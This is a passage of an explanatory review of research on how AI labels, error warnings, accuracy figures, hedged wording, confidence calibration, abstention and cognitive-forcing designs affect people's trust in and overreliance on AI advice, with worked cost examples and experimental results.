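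Studies more often find that people trust content less when it has an AI label, even if the content is accurate. Lin and Zhang cite Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 1,059 German adults the same accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half believed it came from a chatbot and half believed it came from a scientist. The average credibility rating was 4.96 out of 7 for the chatbot and 5.38 for the scientist.

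Greussing and colleagues had expected the chatbot to do better because people supposedly see machines as more objective than humans, but their participants rated the scientist as more objective. HKUST found that people see machines as neutral when decisions are unfavourable, but this belief evidently doesn't extend to every kind of advice. A label may therefore raise trust in one setting and lower it in another.

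### Labels and persuasion

Much of the research on labels measures how persuasive people find a message. In the studies that Lin and Zhang review, labels lowered people's ratings of the quality and strength of arguments about vaccines, vaping and medical advice. In some of these studies, people also said they were less willing to follow health advice from an AI.

People can rate an argument as weak and still be influenced by it. In experiments by Spearing and colleagues, published by the Royal Society, AI-written misinformation affected participants' reasoning regardless of where they thought it came from. A label doesn't give readers accurate information to replace the misinformation.

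This makes ratings a poor measure of what labels achieve. A platform could add labels, see in a survey that users trust AI-written posts less, and conclude that the policy works, even though the posts mislead as many people as before.

### Warnings that a chatbot can be wrong

Kıyak and colleagues asked medical students to make diagnoses using ChatGPT's advice, with or without the standard notice telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that the notice did not change how much the students followed the advice. The students presumably already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the notice gave them no help in finding one in a diagnosis.

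Warnings that explain why a chatbot might be wrong have not helped much either. In another experiment by Greussing and colleagues, 508 German adults read a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot. Some first read a disclaimer that the sources of its training data were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's ratings were much more strongly associated with their existing attitudes to chatbots.

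The sample was large enough that the experiment would probably have detected a moderate effect on trust. However, everything ChatAI wrote was correct, so a disclaimer that made people doubt it would have done harm. The experiment shows that the disclaimer had little effect on people's opinions, but not whether it would have helped anyone reject a false answer.

Spearing and colleagues used an article containing false information. Warning readers in advance lowered their trust in AI but did not detectably reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article afterwards seemed to work better, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

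Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and found the evidence for general warnings weak and mixed. They separate three steps that researchers often merge: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to use it. A general warning is meant to prompt the first step. Few of the studies measured suspicion or checking directly, so when a warning fails, it is usually unclear whether people never suspected a mistake, suspected one but didn't check, or checked and missed it.

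Telling people where a system fails seems more useful than a label or general warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues, who told people which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. This improved error detection in three areas. Like the short text that Chiang and Yin tested, this information gave people a reason to check some answers more carefully than others.

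### Warnings when mistakes are visible

The best evidence for general warnings comes from three experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants imagined they were doctors looking for an invented disease, and had to decide whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. An AI system recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right about 50 and wrong about all ten that had one particular mixture, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

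In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, some of 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 new participants and added a group that worked without AI throughout.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on the same mixture after the AI was off |
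|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 13.5% |
| Second | No warning | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The averages point that way, but the difference between the two messages was far from statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. They also cite experiments by Kim and Song, in which performance figures made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether the figure was "80% accuracy" or "20% error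 rate". Giving people a figure may matter more than how it is worded.

It isn't clear that the accuracy figure worked by informing participants, either. Those who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed the most wrong advice, but they gave the best estimate when asked afterwards how often it had been wrong, at 22% on average when the true rate was 17%. People who read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and people who read "80% correct" estimated 35%. The group that read nothing may have followed more wrong advice because nothing had prompted them to look closely while they were working.

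The general warning cut errors by 12.5 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, where the difference was not significant. Combining the two gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16. The warning therefore probably helped a little in this task, but most of the problem remained. Warned participants in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who had no AI.

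More encouragingly, warned participants kept most of the benefit of the AI's right answers. The third experiment also included equally finely balanced pictures on which the AI was right. Participants got 5% of these wrong with the warning and 3% without it, compared with 13% for people who had no AI. The Estonian pupils, by contrast, became more likely to reject ChatGPT's correct solutions.

Vicente and Matute also found that people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off, though warned participants did so somewhat less often. In the third experiment, the unwarned group differed detectably from people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, but showing that requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

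A warning could work here, though it failed with medical students, because the answers were easy to check. Comparing two colours took no medical knowledge, and people without AI got nearly every picture right, so a participant who became suspicious could check the AI's recommendation in a second or two. Looking more closely wouldn't show a lawyer that a case is invented or a patient that a diagnosis is wrong.

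### Accuracy figures for choosing a system

Accuracy figures are more useful when people have to choose a system before seeing any of its answers, as they often do. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market. The 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and weak ones 15%. Participants earned money for every correct decision.

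Some participants knew nothing about the systems. Others saw an accuracy figure for each one. The figure was high for all the good systems and for a third of the weak ones, which resembled products that do well on a published benchmark but badly in practice. The last two columns below are calculated from these numbers.

| Weak systems among the ten | Right answers from a system chosen at random | Right answers from a system with a high accuracy figure |
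|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% of the decisions right on their own. In the market with six weak systems, people would therefore be less accurate if they handed over decisions at random, but more accurate if they chose by the accuracy figure. With nine weak systems, they would be more accurate deciding for themselves than choosing by the figure.

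Participants used the figures to choose better systems. Out of every ten decisions, they got about 1.2 more right in the market with three weak systems and 0.8 more in the market with six. The gain was too small to detect in the market with nine. The figures did not detectably change how often people handed decisions to an AI.

Another group of 30 people faced nine weak systems and one good one. They had enough information to identify the good one every time, but handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues calculate that this cost them 147 coins on average, or about five right answers out of 30. They still did much better than people who had no information. But many of them relied on their own judgement when they could have used a system that was right 90% of the time, much like the people in Berger and colleagues' data who rejected good advice.

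Overreliance is only one of the problems an accuracy statement has to address. People who distrust AI in general may not use a system even if its stated accuracy is high. Even those who sensibly choose a system that is 90% accurate still don't know which of its answers are wrong.

### Telling writers what an AI values

Disclosures can describe an AI's leanings as well as its mistakes. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts on topics such as a favourite food or festival, while an AI suggested how to continue each sentence. Before writing, three of the four groups saw charts of the AI's supposed values, such as how important it considered family, work or religion. The researchers made the charts by asking GPT-4o questions from the World Values Survey, an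 international opinion survey.

The AI's suggestions made up 36.4% of the text written by people who saw no charts. The share was on average a fifth lower in the three groups that saw charts, but only one of them, with a share of 23.8%, differed significantly from the group without charts. That group's texts also resembled one another less.

The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The group that saw no charts completed a questionnaire about their values before writing, while the group with the significant result completed it afterwards, so the questionnaire may account for some of the difference. The analysis also treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which exaggerates its certainty. If people relied on the AI about equally in both texts, the result would no longer meet the paper's own standard for significance.

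It is also unclear whether the charts gave writers useful information about the suggestions, since Gao and colleagues found that most suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the charts. The charts may only have reminded people that an AI can have a point of view, and so encouraged them to use their own words. That may be good when people are writing about their favourite festival. But such texts have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at judging the AI's suggestions or just used them less.

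### Do people stop noticing warnings?

There are two popular explanations for why warnings have weak effects. One is habituation, in which people stop responding to something they see repeatedly. The other is that admitting mistakes can make a system seem honest and therefore more trustworthy.

People can overlook a notice even the first time they see it. In Greussing and colleagues' experiment with the training-data disclaimer, 55% of participants failed a check on what they remembered reading. But leaving these people out did not change the result, so some people evidently noticed the disclaimer and trusted the chatbot about as much anyway.

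These experiments did not test whether a warning wears off over weeks of daily use, because participants saw it in a single session. Its effect did not clearly fade within about 15 minutes. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the gap between people with and without the warning stayed about the same throughout. Someone who has seen the same line in ChatGPT hundreds of times may well respond differently, and testing that would require following people for much longer.

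The idea that warnings raise trust by making a system seem honest has less support. If this were true on average, the training-data disclaimer should have raised trust in the chatbot, but the small differences it made were all in the opposite direction. A warning could still reassure some people and worry others, leaving little overall change. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants how honest the system seemed and check whether those who found it more honest accepted more of its wrong answers.

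### Labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise it. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

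These rules can usefully stop a company from passing off a chatbot as a member of staff, but they do much less to reduce unwarranted authority. Article 50 does not require a chatbot's provider to tell users how often it is wrong, or on which questions. People who open ChatGPT already know they are using AI, so the exception for obvious cases may mean they learn nothing new. For published text, a bare label is the kind of notice that lowered belief in true posts and raised it in false ones in Lin and Zhang's study.

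Lin and Zhang propose adding a second notice to the label, stating that nobody has independently verified the information, but they did not test this. If the notice appeared on every AI-written post, it would be another general warning, and true posts would probably lose credibility along with false ones. It could be more useful if it appeared only on posts that nobody had checked.

### Who answers for the mistake

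Organisations may also hope that a warning will protect them when their chatbot gets something wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Blanchard and colleagues report that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate entity. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for misleading information on its website, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site.

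The case wasn't about whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. But if a customer doesn't have to compare the chatbot's answer with another page of the website, a line telling customers to check important information may not shift much responsibility to them either. Blanchard and colleagues think disclosure offers limited legal protection.

Professionals who use a chatbot in their work are in a different position from its customers. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. According to Blanchard and colleagues, these courts treated the false citations as a failure to check, not as an excusable fault in the tool. A lawyer can hardly plead that the chatbot gave no warning, since looking up the cases was the lawyer's job with or without one.

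## Does saying how reliable a particular answer is work better?

Telling people how likely a particular answer is to be wrong can work better than a general warning because it shows them which answers to check, and people do respond to this information. But AI systems in 2026 still express high confidence in many wrong answers, which makes those mistakes harder to catch.

Suppose the paralegal's chatbot gives her 100 answers, and 90 are right. As before, a mistake costs her firm $200, and checking an answer takes an hour and costs $40. She checks an answer only if she expects checking to save more than $40.

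| What she learns | Answers she checks | Cost of checking | Mistakes caught | Money saved by catching them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 90% average | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| A general warning that lowers her estimate to 70% for every answer | 100 | $4,000 | 10 | $2,000 |
| 80 answers are 95% likely to be right, and 20 are 70% likely | 20 | $800 | 6 | $1,200 |

The general warning costs the firm more than it saves. Stating how reliable each answer is leaves the firm $400 better off, although the firm misses four mistakes among the answers marked 95%.

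### What a calibrated 70% means

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

> Expected calibration error = the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of answers in each

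Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence signal useful. The invented systems below all answer the same 300 questions equally well and differ only in the confidence they display.

| | Answers right | Calibrated system | System that always shows 70% | Overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 90 | 90% | 70% | 99% |
| 100 medium questions | 70 | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 100 hard questions | 50 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
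| Calibration error | | 0 points | 0 points | 25 points |
| AUC | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The last row gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The system that always shows 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it shows users only its overall accuracy. The overconfident system ranks its answers as well as the calibrated system whose confidence varies, so it would help someone who knew that its 90% means 50%, but most users won't know that.

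### "I'm not sure, but…"

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing so with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

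| | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. However, the two wordings did not differ significantly on either measure, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak.

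The hedges appeared at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people react to expressions of doubt, but not how much an informative signal would help. As expected with random hedges, people in the first-person group were warier of hedged answers (the criterion rose from −0.79 to −0.59) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′, was about 1.3 with and without a hedge).

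First-person doubt also seems to have spread to answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal group got 32.8% right when the wrong answer had no hedge and 48.0% when it had one. Participants who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group), which would be a reason to doubt everything it wrote. Kim and colleagues did not test whether doubt spread more with first-person wording, and the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, impersonal wording might be better at directing doubt to particular answers, even though its overall effect was weaker.

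In their study, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, hedging would improve people's final answers if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers were right. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would lower accuracy by hedging at random, but could raise it by hedging on a group of answers that are right only 60% of the time.

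Part of the benefit probably came from participants checking answers themselves. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

A language model's internal probabilities often contain information that its users never see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information users miss, in the same experiments that found people were more confident in longer answers. The paper defines the calibration gap as the difference between the model's confidence in an answer and the confidence of a person who has read only the answer's text.

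Each participant read 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only about 50% to 63% of the time.

| AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones | The model's own confidence | People who read its explanation |
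|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at judging which answers were correct, while the models' own probabilities were considerably more informative. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the explanations don't convey the model's uncertainty. People who rate answers during training may prefer long, convincing ones, which teaches the model to write them, or a model that has already committed to an answer may produce whatever text best supports it. The researchers did not test either idea.

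In a second set of experiments, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in answers of three lengths. Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain. Longer answers did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They reanalysed the judgements they had already collected, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match, for example where a participant had read "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

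But the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to correct an answer they doubted. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing which answers to doubt helps only if people can act on the doubt, for example by looking the answer up or asking someone who knows.

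### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold the answers it is least sure of. If the paralegal's chatbot withheld the 20 answers marked 70%, she would see six fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones. She might also treat the remaining 80 differently.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how withholding some advice affects people's response to the rest. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose, and could change each one after seeing an AI's advice. One group learned that the AI would give a recommendation only when its input was likely to help, and for two of the first six decisions this group saw only "No advice available." The other group received advice every time. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation in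 the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the confident participants and the others (p = .016), although the fall among the others was not significant by itself. Participants' initial accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their response seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

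Abstention may have stopped confident people from tiring of the advice. In an exploratory analysis of cases in which their first answer was wrong, their acceptance of the advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, when it sometimes declined. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to a lighter mental burden, since confident participants found the tasks less demanding when the AI sometimes declined. But they estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance among these participants.

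The AI declined at random and its advice was always correct, so accepting more of that advice could only help or make no difference. A real system that declines when it is unsure will still give some wrong answers, and confident users may accept more of those too. They might also assume that the system has checked every answer it gives, although abstention did not detectably raise confident participants' faith in the AI's recommendations here.

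### Where the signals come from

Several methods produce the estimates behind these signals. An interface can show an estimate as a number, a hedged phrase, a traffic light like the one Qazi and colleagues showed physicians, or highlighting on doubtful words.

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to 100%. This doesn't work as well for longer answers, because a model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same fact. For trivia questions, they therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Users of ordinary chatbots usually can't see these probabilities.

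In **repeated sampling**, a program asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) call one such measure semantic entropy. It is 0.33 if nine of ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Repeated sampling might have exposed the six invented court cases, since a model that is making up a case may give a different name each time. It can't expose a mistake that the model repeats every time.

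With **stated confidence**, the model writes how sure it is, as a percentage or in words. This requires no access to its internal probabilities, but according to Steyvers and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues found it less accurate than reading those probabilities directly.

**Disagreement between models.** A program puts the same question to several models, or has them examine one another's answers, and treats disagreement as a warning. Feng and colleagues (2024) had models collaborate to decide when one should decline to answer. But models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake. Agreement would offer little protection on questions like those Yazan and colleagues chose, where the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results.

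### How well calibrated are models in 2026?

Calibration varies widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34 for the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini Pro's error had fallen from 20 points in version 2.5. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

Calibration also varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for users because they most need a warning when a question is hard.

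The most worrying figures come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Someone who took the figure literally would expect one wrong answer in 50 and get about nine. Nearly every answer had a similarly high figure, so it did little to help users choose which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one version of the test and mildly overconfident in the other.

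High confidence is more trustworthy in some models than in others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that no model was well calibrated on proof tasks, and that the best three had an average calibration error of 12 or 13 points. But at the highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2's error was under 1 point, while Gemini 3.1's was 12. A user who has learned to trust one model when it says it is "very sure" therefore can't assume that another model is as reliable when it says the same.

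An overconfident model may still give higher chances to the answers that are more likely to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher chances to the problems it did settle. Developers can correct this overconfidence by lowering the displayed figures to match past results, provided the new questions resemble the old ones. If right and wrong answers receive the same figure, lowering it doesn't help users tell them apart.

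### When a wrong answer looks certain

The main weakness of confidence signals is that people also respond to them when they are inaccurate. Hedging makes people doubt even correct answers, and a display of certainty reassures them about wrong ones. If the paralegal's chatbot is overconfident, she may do worse with the signal than without it.

Suppose checking an answer now takes her 18 minutes and costs $12. Without a signal, each check still saves her $20 on average, so she checks all 100 answers and catches all ten mistakes. Now the chatbot marks 80 answers as 95% likely to be right. Checking one of those seems to save only $10 on average, so she skips them. If the chatbot is calibrated, she misses four mistakes, which cost her $800, less than the $960 she would have spent on checking. But if eight of the ten mistakes are among those 80 answers, she loses $1,600 to save $960, and she has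 no reason to suspect that she should have checked them.

In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants' rate of "misuse", or overreliance, was 41.3% when an AI displayed too much confidence, compared with 28.2% when its confidence was accurate. Only 26% of those who saw the overconfident AI noticed the problem. They also trusted the AI about as much as the other participants did, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed it.

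If an AI shows too little confidence, people may instead reject good answers or waste time checking them. Even when the displayed confidence wasn't deliberately miscalibrated, participants in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) who saw it overrelied on the AI less but underrelied on it more than those who didn't. Showing confidence there seems to have traded one error for the other, as a general warning can.

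Better calibration reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. Even if the figure is exactly right, four of the 80 answers marked 95% are wrong, and the paralegal is least likely to look for those mistakes. When a single mistake could be disastrous, as with a citation in a court brief, a high figure is a poor reason to skip a quick check.

### Telling people where a system fails

Developers can also test a system on many cases, find the kinds it often gets wrong, and warn users when they meet one. Because these warnings don't rely on the system's own confidence, they can flag wrong answers that it gives with complete confidence, but only if someone has already found that kind of error.

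*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 participants, who each classified 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or bird photographs. One group worked alone, and a second had advice from a simulated AI that was supposedly 90% accurate. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only three of ten cases of particular kinds, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A third group had the same advice plus a notice on those ten cases, for example that the AI was "20% accurate for this type of instance".

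Blanchard and colleagues say in their review that these notices improved error detection in all three areas, but the original results are more modest. People with both the AI and the notices were significantly more accurate than people working alone on the review and bird tasks, but not on the satellite images, which people classified about 90% correctly without help. Adding notices to the AI did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

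The notices clearly helped people catch mistakes in only one set of cases, where the AI confused two species of woodpecker. People could tell these birds apart on their own, so they could correct the AI once they knew to doubt it. The notices may also have made people more willing to follow the AI on ordinary cases, which would be useful, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results for reviews are more puzzling, because even people who couldn't spot a fake should have found the notices easy to use. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten marked ones would have got 26 of 30 right. Someone who always followed the AI would have got 22, and participants who saw the notices averaged fewer. Cabrera and colleagues suggest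 that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A notice with an explicit instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one.

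## Does making people think first reduce deference?

Making people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce overreliance, but researchers have not shown that it reliably improves decisions. In the best-known experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions but were no more accurate overall. Later experiments on psychiatric decisions and chatbot conversations found no clear benefit.

People can skim a lesson, an explanation or a warning, but cognitive forcing adds a step to the interface that they must complete before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that make a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos,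 2021) cites studies in which such steps improved diagnoses more than teaching clinicians about bias beforehand.

### Forms of cognitive forcing

| Form | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Answer first | Gives an answer, then sees the AI's and can keep or change their own |
| Delay | Waits for the AI's answer to appear |
| Answer on request | Clicks a button to see the AI's answer |
| Partial answer | Works out the rest of a solution or explanation |
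| Evidence without a recommendation | Decides after reading evidence for and against each option |

None of these guarantees that people think, since they can look at their phones during a delay, click the button at once, or type a careless first answer. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions more demanding steps for chatbots, called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate", which push users to consider their own decision before they rely on a language model that may be inventing facts.

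The most radical change is to present evidence without a recommendation, which leaves the user no answer to accept. Miller (2023) calls this "evaluative AI" and contrasts it with the usual approach, in which a system recommends an option and then justifies it. If the paralegal asked whether a judgment still stood, an ordinary chatbot would say yes and give reasons. An evaluative system would show her later cases supporting each answer and let her decide.

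She could still defer to the system's choice of cases. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) points out that the system usually produces this evidence without any input from the user. If the system left out the one case that overturned the judgment, she might never know.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants chose one ingredient to remove and another to replace it, from lists of about ten. The best swap replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour.

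A simulated AI suggested ingredient swaps and identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could spot the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

Two designs showed the suggestions immediately, with estimates of how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Three forcing designs made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the same information. For comparison, some participants worked without AI.

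| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Copied the AI's whole swap | | 30% | 26% |
| **All meals** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best swap | 17% | 35% | 33% |

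Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI by 16 percentage points when people chose which ingredient to remove, but the reduction for the whole swap was not significant. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI.

Over all meals, forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy, probably because it also made people reject some correct suggestions. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, about 72% of people removed the right ingredient with simple explanations and 67% with forcing. These are rough estimates, and the difference may be due to chance. At those rates, forcing would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The simulated AI was wrong in a quarter, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

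The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but only about 44 people used each one, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions. The experiment therefore can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. The button may also have reduced overreliance without making anyone think harder, since people who never clicked it had no suggestion to follow.

### Who benefited, and who liked it

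The evidence from this experiment that people dislike the designs that protect them best is weaker than it sounds, though researchers often cite it. On a five-point scale, participants' average agreement that they would like to use the system frequently was 3.62 with forcing designs and 3.78 with simple explanations, and trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was significant. Participants did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64.

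The claim rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it. That could mean that effective designs annoy people, or that people who trust an AI more are more likely to follow its mistakes, whatever the design.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people with high scores, cognitive forcing reduced the share who removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested from 77% to 57%. Among people with low scores, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in choosing the best swap rose from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring group and from 3% to 6% in the low-scoring group.

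These figures suggest that forcing people to think first helps those who already like to think, and so could widen the gap between them and everyone else. But a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in choosing the ingredient to remove rose significantly in both groups, by 21 and 17 points.

Enjoying thinking did not protect people by itself, either. With simple explanations, high scorers followed the wrong suggestion more often than low scorers, who made more mistakes of their own. High scorers seemed to gain most from the forcing designs, but they liked and trusted them significantly less than the simple ones. Low scorers rated the two about equally.

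*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people with high need for cognition also benefited more from explanations without recommendations. Evaluative AI might have the same problem, because it leaves even more of the work to the user.

### Biased advice in psychiatric emergencies

Forcing has failed in a more serious setting, psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants. None reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with low need for cognition.

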